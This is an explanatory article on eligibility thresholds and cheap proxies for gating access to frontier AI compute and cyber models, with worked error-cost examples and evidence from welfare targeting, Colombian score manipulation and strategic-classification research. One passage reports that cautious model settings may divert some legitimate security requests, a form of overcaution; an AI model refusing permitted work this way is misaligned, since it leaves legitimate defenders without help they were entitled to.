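# Eligibility thresholds and cheap proxies for access to frontier AI compute and models

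## What an eligibility test is and what its mistakes cost

An eligibility test is a rule for deciding who may have something that its owner or a government restricts. Welfare agencies use such tests to hand out benefits, and banks use them to grant loans. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies and governments use them to control access to the fastest chips, large amounts of rented computing time and the most capable models. Sometimes they restrict access because there aren't enough machines to meet demand, and sometimes because misuse would be dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team will also find them for people who want to extort the hospital.

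The gatekeeper, meaning whoever decides who gets access, can seldom measure what it cares about, such as honesty or harmlessness. It instead checks a passport, a certificate or a chip's rated speed, which often indicate those qualities. When they don't, the gatekeeper lets in someone it should have kept out, or keeps out someone it should have let in. Designing a test is hard mainly because the easy ways to reduce one of these mistakes increase the other.

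### One applicant and the basic terms

Suppose a penetration tester works alone, and companies pay her to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. She asks an AI company for *trusted access*, which gives vetted users a more capable model, or one with fewer safeguards, than the public gets. The company wants to know whether she will use its cyber model to defend systems or to attack them. Her intent is the *target trait*, which is what the gatekeeper wants to know but cannot observe directly.

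So the company judges by a *proxy*, an easily observed feature that stands in for the target trait. The proxy might be an identity document, or a score that combines an applicant's documents with her work history. Real programmes weigh several things at once. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among its factors. The *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which treatment changes. If the company admits applicants who score 60 or above, it accepts someone at 60 and rejects someone at 59, even though the two may be very similar.

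The company makes a *false refusal* if she is honest and scores 55, and a *false admission* if she is a criminal and scores 70. The *base rate* is the share of malicious people among all who apply. *Gaming* means changing the proxy, or the report of it, without changing the target trait. For example, a criminal can raise her score by acquiring a respectable-looking employer without changing her plans. When the proxy is a number, gaming can cause *bunching*, an unusual cluster of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold. Economists have studied how applicants respond to published rules most closely in welfare programmes.

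Other fields have their own names for the two mistakes. For identity documents, the FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, defines a false accept rate, the share of checks on fake documents that wrongly confirm them as genuine, and a false reject rate, the share of checks on genuine documents that wrongly reject them. "False negative" is best avoided, because it means a missed spy in the security screening literature but a wrongly rejected honest person in some of the literature on identity checks.

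A perfect document check would still make false admissions, because criminals can hold genuine passports. A low false accept rate shows only that a system measures the proxy well. It is much harder to measure how closely the proxy tracks intent.

### Chips, computing time and models

How much a gatekeeper can learn and undo depends on what it controls. A chip is a physical good, so the seller or licensing authority tests the buyer once, before delivery, and afterwards the chip works for whoever holds it. Possessing a chip also reveals little about what it will be used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is much more dual-use (good for both harmless and harmful ends) than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools.

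A provider that rents out computing time keeps the machine, so it can cut a customer off later. It can also run a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, in which a seller verifies who a customer is. Banks developed these checks against money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies apply them to customers above a set amount of computing power and log what those customers use, so that access can be traced and revoked. The amount is speed multiplied by time. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Rules about chips are based on speed, while rules about finished models are usually based on the total number of operations.

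A company that offers a model over the internet has the finest control, because it can grant or refuse each request. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it diverted some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, one of Anthropic's product heads said that the cautious settings might also divert some legitimate security work, which would be a false refusal of an individual request.

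The content of a request is not enough to establish its purpose. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built on known software vulnerabilities, is based on the observation that the help a maintainer needs to diagnose a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests on several dimensions relevant to attack and defence, because refusing by topic alone is too crude. These dimensions would be a better proxy for purpose than topic alone, but still an imperfect one.

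Regulators also test models themselves. The "applicant" is then the model and the target trait is its dangerous capability, so the developer's intentions may be irrelevant.

### Why gatekeepers settle for proxies

Heim and Koessler defend using *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to identify models that might cause large-scale harm. They concede that risk estimates and tests of a model's capabilities track risk more closely. The main advantages of training compute are that a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can also confirm the figure without disclosing the developer's proprietary details.

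They conclude that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and generally should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must ultimately take. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but takes in more harmless ones, and nobody yet knows enough about the risks to say where to set it.

The same reasons apply to people, whose intentions also can't be observed. A thorough investigation of the penetration tester might mean interviewing her clients, whom her contracts may forbid her to name. Even if she agreed to it and the company had unlimited money, it could not observe what she means to do next month. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch a program or break into it.

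Governments have tried to detect intent more directly with the polygraph. The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, and found no available technique that did better. Although the review is old and focuses on spies, its statistical reasoning applies to any search for a few bad people among many good ones, and it carries over to AI access almost unchanged.

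### Trading one mistake for the other

Accuracy, threshold and base rate determine how many mistakes a test makes. Greater accuracy reduces both kinds of mistake. The National Research Council explains that, at a given accuracy, a gatekeeper can make one kind rarer only by moving the threshold, which always makes the other more common.

At the report's release, the committee's chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, illustrated this with a hypothetical example (Fienberg 2002, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*). An agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. If it sets the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent. If it moves the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches just two spies. Both results assume the polygraph is more accurate than the committee expected it to be in the field.

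Of the three factors, the base rate has by far the largest effect. The National Research Council counts how many innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. That number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. A test can therefore work well on a few suspects and badly on a whole workforce. The council adds that nobody knows the true base rate in any screening setting. AI companies don't know it either, because they learn only of the attackers they catch.

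Identity checks show the trade-off between rejecting genuine documents and accepting fakes. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems for validating identity documents. One wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a strict system can still be inaccurate.

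In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people photograph their identity cards and themselves for five commercial systems. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of these genuine applicants, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The study did not measure fraud, so it cannot show how much fraud the systems prevented in exchange for these rejections. One of the systems also rejected Black participants, and participants with darker skin, more often than chance would explain.

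After an earlier round of the government's tests, its researchers advised buyers to choose document checks with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. None of the five systems in the study by Fatima and colleagues had a rejection rate that low, although those rates cover the whole procedure, including the selfie.

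### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for access to a restricted cyber model. Twenty are malicious, a base rate of 2%, and the other 980 are honest. A cheap test costs $5 per applicant, stops 80% of the malicious applicants and refuses 10% of the honest ones. A more accurate test costs $500 per applicant, stops 95% of the malicious and refuses 2% of the honest. Within each group, the two tests' results are independent.

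The company could use no test, the cheap one or the accurate one. It could also use a *two-stage test*, which gives everyone the cheap test and then gives some applicants the accurate one. In one form, *review of refusals*, applicants who fail the cheap test take the accurate one, and the company admits anyone who passes either. In the other, the company *requires both*, so applicants who pass the cheap test take the accurate one, and the company admits only those who pass both.

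| Design | Expected false admissions | Expected false refusals | Testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| Cheap test only | 4 | 98 | $5,000 |
| Accurate test only | 1 | 19.6 | $500,000 |
| Cheap test, accurate review of refusals | 4.8 | 2.0 | $62,000 |
| Both tests required | 0.2 | 115.6 | $448,000 |

The last two rows require some calculation. The cheap test refuses 114 applicants, of whom 16 are malicious and 98 are honest. Reviewing them costs $57,000 on top of the initial $5,000. The accurate test wrongly clears 5% of the 16 malicious applicants, or 0.8 on average, in addition to the four the cheap test had already cleared. It also wrongly refuses 2% of the 98 honest applicants, or about two people.

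If the company requires both tests, 886 people pass the cheap one, of whom 882 are honest and four are attackers. Giving them the accurate test costs $443,000. That test lets through 5% of the attackers and refuses 17.6 honest people, in addition to the 98 the cheap test already refused.

When the two tests' errors are independent, their error rates multiply for the mistake that the design is meant to prevent. Reviewing refusals reduces an honest applicant's chance of being shut out to 10% × 2%, or 0.2%. Requiring both tests reduces an attacker's chance of getting in to 20% × 5%, or 1%. Each design makes the other mistake somewhat more common than it is with the cheap test alone. The National Research Council calls the two forms serial and parallel testing and notes that doctors use serial tests to confirm a diagnosis before acting and parallel tests to rule out a disease.

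### Putting the mistakes on one scale

To choose between the designs, the company has to weigh attackers admitted against defenders refused and money spent. The expected loss does this in one line:

Loss = H × false admissions + B × false refusals + testing cost

H is the harm, in dollars, that an average malicious applicant does once admitted, and B is the benefit lost when the company refuses an average honest one. The National Research Council notes that minimising the expected cost of errors is a widely used criterion for classifying people or cases. The formula adds the price of the tests to that expected cost.

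If B is $2,000, admitting everyone costs 20H. Review of refusals costs 4.8H plus $65,920, which is $62,000 for testing and about $3,900 for the honest people it refuses. The two costs are equal when 15.2H is $65,920, so H is about $4,300. If attackers do less harm than that on average, the company does best with no test. Review of refusals is best when H is between about $4,300 and $124,500, the accurate test for everyone is best between about $124,500 and $175,100, and requiring both tests is best above that.

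The cheap test alone is not the best choice at any value of H. Its 98 false refusals cost $196,000. For another $57,000, the company can review them and let 96 honest people back in, at roughly $590 each, but the review also admits 0.8 more attackers. If attackers are harmful enough for that increase to outweigh the saving, giving everyone the accurate test is better than either option.

Compared with using the accurate test alone, requiring both tests avoids 0.8 of a false admission but adds 96 false refusals. Those refusals cost about $192,000, and the savings on testing are $52,000. The net cost of about $140,000 is why H has to be so high before the stricter design is worthwhile.

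Formulas like this one can seem more precise than they are. The National Research Council declined to recommend a quantitative cost-benefit analysis for polygraph screening because the estimates were weak and reasonable people disagreed about the values. The council's report also describes how analysts usually handle such uncertainty, by varying the doubtful numbers to see whether the choice changes. A company that uses the formula this way needs to know only whether H is nearer to $50,000 or to $500,000.

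### When the malicious learn the cheap test

Now suppose the malicious applicants learn how the cheap test works and adapt, so that it stops only 20% of them. The results for honest applicants stay the same. False admissions rise from 4.8 to 16.2 if the company reviews refusals, and from 0.2 to 0.8 if it requires both tests.

False admissions rise by a similar proportion in both designs, 3.4 times in one and four times in the other, but the difference in the number of people wrongly admitted is large. Under review of refusals, a pass on the cheap test is final, so the sixteen attackers who now pass it are admitted without another check. Where the company requires both tests, the same sixteen still have to take the accurate test. The ranges of H over which each design is best shift accordingly.

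| Best design | H when the cheap test stops 80% | H when the cheap test stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No test | below $4,300 | below $15,800 |
| Cheap test, accurate review of refusals | $4,300 to $124,500 | $15,800 to $31,500 |
| Accurate test only | $124,500 to $175,100 | $31,500 to $730,400 |
| Both tests required | above $175,100 | above $730,400 |

When attackers can game the cheap test, reviewing refusals is the best policy in only a narrow range of cases. In most of the cases where it is no longer best, giving everyone the accurate test is. Requiring both tests also becomes harder to justify, because the cheap test still refuses 98 honest people but stops few attackers.

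A cheap test can also give false assurance once attackers learn to pass it. Before any test, 2% of applicants are malicious. Among those who pass the cheap test, 0.45% are malicious while the test works and 1.8% once attackers have learned it, at which point the company learns almost nothing from a pass. The company may not notice the change, since about as many people pass as before. The National Research Council found a similar hazard in federal agencies, where officials tended to regard anyone who had passed a polygraph as cleared of suspicion, and it warned them against relaxing other precautions as a result.

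### What the example leaves out

The assumption that the two tests err independently is often false. If both rely on the same paperwork, a freelancer without an employer's letter will do badly on both. The National Research Council notes that any such dependence shrinks the gain from combining tests. In the extreme case, the 98 honest people refused by the cheap test include everyone the accurate test would wrongly refuse, so review leaves 19.6 false refusals instead of two. Likewise, if the one attacker who can fool the accurate test can also fool the cheap one, requiring both tests admits one attacker instead of 0.2, which is no better than using the accurate test alone.

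The example also holds the number of applicants at 1,000, although a test changes who applies. Some attackers will not risk an investigation, and the table leaves out the benefit of deterring them. Some honest people also stay away because they fear a false result or dislike the questions. If the $500 test deterred 50 honest applicants, the table would leave out a loss of $100,000. The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraph screening deterred some spies, but found strikingly little scientific evidence on what produces deterrence.

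Finally, H and B are averages over very different people. Refusing someone who defends a water utility does more damage than refusing a hobbyist. Some refused attackers will find another tool, and OpenAI expects other providers to release many cyber-capable models, including ones anyone can download. H should therefore count only the harm that an attacker could not have done without this model.

Harm varies even more. The National Research Council cites a study of 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994. Many were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets, but a successful spy can do enormous damage. Skilled attackers are probably also better at passing tests. Suppose the four malicious applicants the cheap test misses would each do $1 million of harm, and the sixteen it stops would each do $10,000. The test then stops 80% of the malicious applicants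 but prevents only about 4% of the harm.

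## Poverty scores in welfare programmes

The error rates in the worked example were hypothetical, but economists have measured real ones in welfare programmes, where governments have scored millions of people for eligibility. These programmes try to identify poverty, which most governments define by how much a household consumes per person. Researchers can measure consumption, but not intent, by questioning a sample of households in detail, so they can count a poverty test's mistakes directly.

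### How the score works

An ordinary means test admits people whose income is below a limit, so it needs income records. In developing countries, most potential recipients work informally and have no such records, as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) explain in *Targeting the Poor*. Many governments instead use a *proxy means test*, which Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) describe as a score based on a few easily observed characteristics that suggest whether a household is poor, such as its size and the sex of its head. The score often also includes housing quality and possessions such as a motorbike, on the assumption that these are harder to hide from a surveyor than income.

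The weights come from a regression. The government takes an existing survey that recorded both the consumption and the visible characteristics of a sample of households, and fits an equation to it:

Predicted consumption = a + b₁ × (first characteristic) + b₂ × (second characteristic) + …

The regression finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and so on that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual consumption. Surveyors then visit households whose consumption nobody has measured, record the same characteristics and put them into the equation. Each household's predicted consumption is its score, and the government admits the households with the lowest scores.

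The Indonesian government's poverty score, which Alatas and colleagues tested, used 49 indicators, including the type of roof and the household head's education. Each district had its own equation because the best predictors of poverty varied from place to place. On average, the equations explained 48% of the variation in consumption among the surveyed households.

An equation that explains only half the variation in consumption tends to overestimate the consumption of poor households and underestimate that of rich ones. With an R² of 0.48, a household whose actual consumption is one unit below the average has a prediction only about 0.48 units below it. If the government admits everyone whose prediction falls below a fixed poverty line, it will exclude many poor households.

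In *A poor means test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) used data from nine African countries and found that standard proxy means tests helped to filter out people who were not poor but also excluded many who were, which reduced the programmes' effect on poverty. Methods that concentrate on the poor generally did better, including quantile regression, which can fit the equation to the lower part of the consumption distribution instead of the average.

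Some errors would remain whatever weights the score used. A family with a large house may fall into poverty when its main earner becomes ill, but an asset score will still place the family among the better off.

### Asset scores and neighbours' judgement

The family's neighbours probably know about the illness. Alatas and colleagues therefore compared the asset score with neighbours' judgement in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three selection methods and fixed the number of recipients in advance. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

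In the first group, surveyors went door to door and a computer calculated the scores. In the second, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by telling a facilitator where to place its name card on a string hung across the room. The third group combined the two methods. Villagers ranked every household, and surveyors then applied the asset score to the households ranked poorest. They checked one and a half times as many households as could be paid.

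An independent company had measured consumption in a sample of households beforehand. The researchers counted a mistake whenever a household below the poverty line, about $2 per person per day, received nothing or a household above it was paid. The figures below for the ranking and the hybrid are the asset-score average plus each method's estimated difference from it.

| | Asset score | Community ranking | Hybrid |
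|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households paid (false admissions) | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households left out (false refusals) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Complaints in each village's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Administrative cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The asset score made the fewest mistakes, but it still left out more than half of the poor. In a village of 100 households that matched the sample, about 35 would be poor. A programme using the score would pay 17 of them and leave out 18, and it would also pay 12 households that were not poor. Consumption surveys also contain errors, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower for all three methods.

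The three-point difference in overall accuracy was only weakly significant and had little practical effect. Most of the extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, for whom a wrong decision matters least. Alatas and colleagues simulated monthly payments of about $10, as in Indonesia's national programme. In the simulation, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the asset score and to 32.0% with either alternative. That half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

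Villagers preferred their own ranking to the asset score. Where they had used their own ranking, 94% of neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate, compared with 57% under the asset score. Legitimacy matters to a government handing out money. During the national programme, which combined local leaders' lists with an asset score, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over who was on the list.

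The villagers also seem to have judged poverty by something other than low consumption. Their ranking agreed less well with measured consumption than the asset score did, but much better with how people privately rated their neighbours and themselves. For example, they considered widows poorer than their spending suggested. Some of the error in the table is therefore disagreement about which trait to measure. A gatekeeper has to decide what it means by "poor", or by "trustworthy", before it can say which of two tests is more accurate.

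The hybrid, a two-stage test, was no more accurate than the ranking alone and cost more than twice as much. The designers had hoped to save money by visiting fewer homes, but the meetings cost more than any savings from this. The second stage also could not help a poor household that its neighbours had ranked as too well off, because no surveyor visited it. The earlier worked example made two-stage tests look attractive partly because it assumed independent errors and a second stage far more accurate than the first. It is not clear that either assumption was true in Indonesia.

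Unlike a formula, people ranking households may also tire and become less accurate. Ranking a village took 1.7 hours on average, and the researchers shuffled the cards to test whether accuracy declined during the ranking. In villages that relied on the ranking alone, the last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, though this estimate falls just short of conventional significance.

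The experiment found no sign that local leaders steered money to their relatives. Leaders and their families were less likely to receive money under the community ranking than under the asset score. But only $3 was at stake and the exercise ended within weeks, so people had little reason or time to manipulate either method. The score's 30% error rate was therefore measured before people had done much to game it.

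### Colombia after officials learned the formula

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households for a national register called SISBEN, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for a wide range of other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers.

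Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians exploited the system from early on, adapting their methods to what people knew about it. At first, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. This timing was strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

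Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal administrators the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the distribution of scores had a sharp break exactly at the cut-off of 47, with far more families just below it than just above. The break grew over the following years. Before 1998, any break was too small to distinguish from noise.

Scores can cluster for innocent reasons, so bunching of this kind needs to be checked against other data. In their 2010 draft, the source of the detailed figures here, Camacho and Conover compare the register with household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody gained anything by giving a false answer in those surveys, and the same score calculated from them had no break at 47. Camacho and Conover also consider whether officials had become better at finding the poor. If so, the share of interviews conducted in poorer neighbourhoods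 should have risen, but it hardly changed.

To find out how the scores had been changed, the two economists recalculated each one from the recorded answers. They usually got the same result, so in most places someone had altered the answers rather than just the final score. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They had identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

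A wider search for families with nearly identical answers within the same municipality and month found about 415,000 people, or 2.3% of the 18 million in the urban data. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The total depends on how many repeated answers count as suspicious, and it leaves out cases where an official varied the answers.

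The 45,000 people with a score of 31 also show a weakness of bunching as evidence. Their score is so far below the threshold of 47 that a search for clusters near it would have missed them. Careless or cautious cheats may overshoot a threshold in this way. Even where bunching does show that somebody responded to a threshold, it gives little information about who did so or how.

Camacho and Conover suggest that officials cheated on behalf of voters to win their support. Their model predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more and less where detection is more likely. In the data, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections and smaller in those with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though they call the second finding only suggestive. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office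 later.

Ordinary households appear to respond less. In an experiment published by Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sverdlin Lisker in 2020, the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to its household register in randomly chosen provinces. Households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a later survey, but the difference faded and television sales did not fall. The questions probably led some people to conceal a television but few, if any, to go without one.

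The two findings are compatible. Giving a false answer takes little effort, and an official with access to the database can enter thousands of them. Giving up a television to improve one's chance of a benefit is a real sacrifice, and it is harder to justify for a family that does not know how much the television counts. The risk of manipulation therefore depends on how hard the proxy is to change and who bears the burden of changing it.

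### A model of gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled this formally in *Strategic Classification*. A gatekeeper publishes a rule, and each applicant reads it and decides whether to change the features it uses. Applicants want to be accepted without too much effort or expense. The gatekeeper wants to classify them correctly based on their original features.

Take the earlier example of a company that admits anyone scoring 60 or more. Let T be the threshold, x an applicant's original score, G the value of admission to her and k the cost of each additional point. An applicant below the threshold needs T − x more points. She buys them if they cost less than admission is worth:

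k × (T − x) < G, which is the same as x > T − G/k

If admission is worth $2,000 and a point costs $200, then G/k is 10 and everyone above 50 gets in. Applicants between 50 and 60 buy just enough points to reach 60, because any more would be wasted. The model predicts bunching at the threshold and an empty stretch just below it. In real data that stretch is seldom completely empty, presumably because some people don't know the rule or can't change their score.

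A gatekeeper that knows G and k can correct for gaming by making the threshold stricter by G/k, which here means raising it from 60 to 70. Applicants who start above 60 can still reach 70, and the rest cannot. The company then admits essentially the same people as it would have if nobody had gamed the original rule.

This accuracy burdens honest applicants. Someone who starts at 61 now has to spend $1,800 to gain nine points that give the company no new information about her. If she thinks it wrong to pad an application, or doesn't know that others do, the company refuses her. Hardt and colleagues leave these expenses out of the gatekeeper's objective, which counts only correct decisions. A company that cares about its applicants would want to add them to its expected-loss calculation.

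The gatekeeper also has to know how hard it is for people to game their scores. If it overestimates how far they can move them, it will refuse people who qualify. Hardt and colleagues tested how sensitive their method was to such errors by using it to detect spam among real reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made their own estimates of what a spammer would lose by changing a message, for instance by removing a link to malicious software. Even when those estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming, their method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one.

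### When gaming costs some people more

So far everyone has paid the same price per point. Suppose instead that an honest freelancer pays $400 per point, because she has to get real documents from busy clients, while a criminal with a good forger pays $100. If admission is worth $2,000 to each of them, the freelancer would pay for at most five points and the criminal for at most 20.

| Threshold | Honest applicants get in if they start above | Malicious applicants get in if they start above |
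|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 40 |
| 70 | 65 | 50 |
| 80 | 75 | 60 |

To keep out malicious applicants who start at 60 or below, the company has to set the threshold at 80, which also excludes honest applicants who start at 75 or below. Moving the threshold shifts both cutoffs by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 15 points, which is the criminal's G/k minus the freelancer's.

The gap widens if access is worth more to the criminal. If it is worth $10,000 to him, he can afford 100 points, and no threshold on a scale from 0 to 100 will keep him out unless he starts at zero. Colombia had a milder version of the problem. A poor family in a municipality with honest officials had to qualify on its real answers, while a better-off family elsewhere could have its answers changed.

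In these examples a single number describes each applicant. Finding the best rule can be much harder when it uses many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change splits into one term for where an applicant starts and another for where she ends up. For more general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even rules that are merely better than their close alternatives cannot be found efficiently. These results concern the worst case and do not affect a gatekeeper who uses a single score and one threshold.

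### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. But some parents might read the new books to their children, who would then become better pupils. Both responses would count as gaming in the model, because a person's correct classification depends only on their original features.

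Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish real improvement from gaming in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*. In their model, people divide their effort among several activities, and the gatekeeper sees only the results. For example, a student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating. Whether a rule encourages studying depends on how much each activity raises the score for a given effort. A gatekeeper can therefore sometimes get more real improvement by changing the weights on the features, while raising the threshold alone may just produce more cheating.

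Poverty scores offer little scope for useful improvement, since a household that sells its motorbike to qualify only makes itself worse off. Some requirements for access to AI can lead to useful changes. A company that must show it stores model outputs securely can forge the evidence, but it can also improve its security, which is what the gatekeeper wants. Requiring documents won't make an applicant who plans an attack give it up, although the prospect of getting caught might.

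### Keeping the formula secret, changing the weights or charging for entry

Hardt and colleagues think keeping the formula secret is an unreliable defence, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out by observing who gets in. Applicants also have good reasons to want to know how a government or company will judge them. Keeping the formula secret for a time may still help, since the break at 47 in Colombia appeared only after officials had the formula.

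A gatekeeper can instead choose weights that still work after they are published. Regression gives a feature a large weight if it predicts the target trait well, however easy it is to change. Hardt and colleagues show the problem with this in a simple case where each feature has a fixed price per unit and applicants can trade one feature for another at those prices. Whatever rule the gatekeeper publishes, applicants look for the cheapest way to satisfy it, and those who get in are always the ones whose original features, weighted by price, add up to more than some amount. The gatekeeper therefore loses nothing by using the prices as weights from the start. This means giving very little weight to a feature that costs almost nothing to fake, even if it predicted well before anyone had a reason to fake it.

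Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight field-tested a related idea in Kenya, where they scored people on how they used their mobile phones. They estimated how hard it was for people to change different kinds of phone use and allowed for this when they set the weights. When participants knew the formulas, these weights produced more accurate decisions than weights from standard machine learning. The method needs good estimates of how hard the score is to game. The researchers could get these by offering people rewards and watching how they responded, but a company can't easily run that experiment on criminals.

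Another remedy is *self-targeting*, in which households must apply before the government checks their eligibility. Applying takes time and travel. In a later report, also called *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that self-targeting in Indonesia reached poorer people than a proxy means test and cost less to administer.

The asset score from the 640 villages shows why this can work. It admitted 48% of poor households and 18% of the others. If the benefit is worth $100, applying is worth $48 on average to a poor household and $18 to a better-off one. An application that costs each household $30 in time and travel will therefore keep away only the better off, provided that people have a fair idea of their chances.

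Alatas and colleagues also varied how burdensome it was to apply. *Self-Targeting*, their paper on the experiment, reports that most of the benefit came from asking people to apply at all, and that increasing the burden further did not improve the selection.

### What carries over to AI access

An AI company should expect its tests to perform worse in use than in trials, as Colombia's poverty score did once officials had the formula. Applicants in a pilot have not yet adapted to the test, so the company needs to measure error rates again later. It should also monitor the people who run the test. In Colombia, municipal offices seem to have produced many of the suspicious records, and the politicians who ran those offices gained from each family admitted. A reseller who earns a commission on each approved customer has a similar incentive.

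Bunching is useful where the proxy is a number and there are many cases to compare. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips designed to fit just under an export limit. Looking for bunching among applicants for a restricted model is less promising, because only 20 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example were malicious, and a few of them just above a threshold would look like chance.

Welfare agencies can also survey a few thousand households and use the answers to set the weights and count the score's mistakes. An AI company can learn only from the attackers it catches, and weights based on them may miss more skilled attackers.

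The harm from a mistake also differs greatly between welfare programmes and AI access. A wrongly admitted household takes one payment, and in Indonesia most of the additional errors involved households near the poverty line. Counting errors was therefore a reasonable way to compare the methods, but it is a poor way to compare tests for attackers because the harm they do varies much more.

Burdensome applications may even deter honest applicants more than malicious ones. The proxy test in the worked example admits 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones. If access is worth $2,000 to an honest applicant and $50,000 to a malicious one, the expected value of applying is $1,800 for the honest applicant and $10,000 for the malicious one. Paperwork and waiting that each applicant values at a loss of $3,000 would therefore deter the honest applicants but not the malicious ones.

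## Allocating public supercomputer time

Governments in Europe and the United States pay for supercomputers that many researchers and companies can use free of charge. There isn't enough computing time for everyone who wants it, so the organisations in charge select projects that have merit and need the machine. A bad choice gives a poor project hours that a better one needed, but it seldom harms anybody. In this respect the schemes are closer to welfare programmes than to schemes for access to restricted cyber models.

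Because supply is fixed, every weak project admitted to a full machine displaces a better one, so a false admission also causes a false refusal. A weak project does little harm when the machine has spare time, and the main mistake to avoid then is refusing a good one.

### Who may apply

ACCESS, a programme that shares out computing systems funded largely by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), screens applicants first by employer. Researchers at US universities, non-profits and companies can lead projects, and their email addresses must match their institutions. Retired and self-employed people cannot lead or join projects. ACCESS also limits who can lead by career stage. Undergraduates can't lead projects, and graduate students can lead only the two smallest kinds, usually with a signed letter from their adviser.

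An affiliation is presumably a proxy for competence and for someone being accountable for the user's conduct. It works badly for a retired professor, who is just as skilled as before but no longer eligible.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member countries, relies more on location and company size. For machines acquired before 2020, it accepts applicants from the EU and from associated countries, including Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Small and medium-sized AI companies can use its industry access routes for free, and other companies can pay for time, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a page from the Finnish supercomputer centre LUMI.

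The EU set up these routes to help small European companies, so location and size are partly what it wants to select for. Sending a large company to the paid service is therefore a policy choice, not a false refusal. Size is a rougher guide to need, because a start-up with ten employees may have plenty of venture capital.

### Three European routes for AI companies

EuroHPC JU offers eligible companies three routes to supercomputer time, depending on how many GPU hours they want. A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

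| Route | Maximum allocation | What the applicant must show | Review | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small amount, for 1 to 3 months | Brief application explaining relevance | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU hours, for 1 to 3 months | Experience with supercomputers and a need for the time | First come, first served | 4 working days |
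| Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU hours, up to a limit for each system, for 3, 6 or 12 months | Innovative research that justifies a large allocation | Technical review and expert panel | 10 working days after a deadline |

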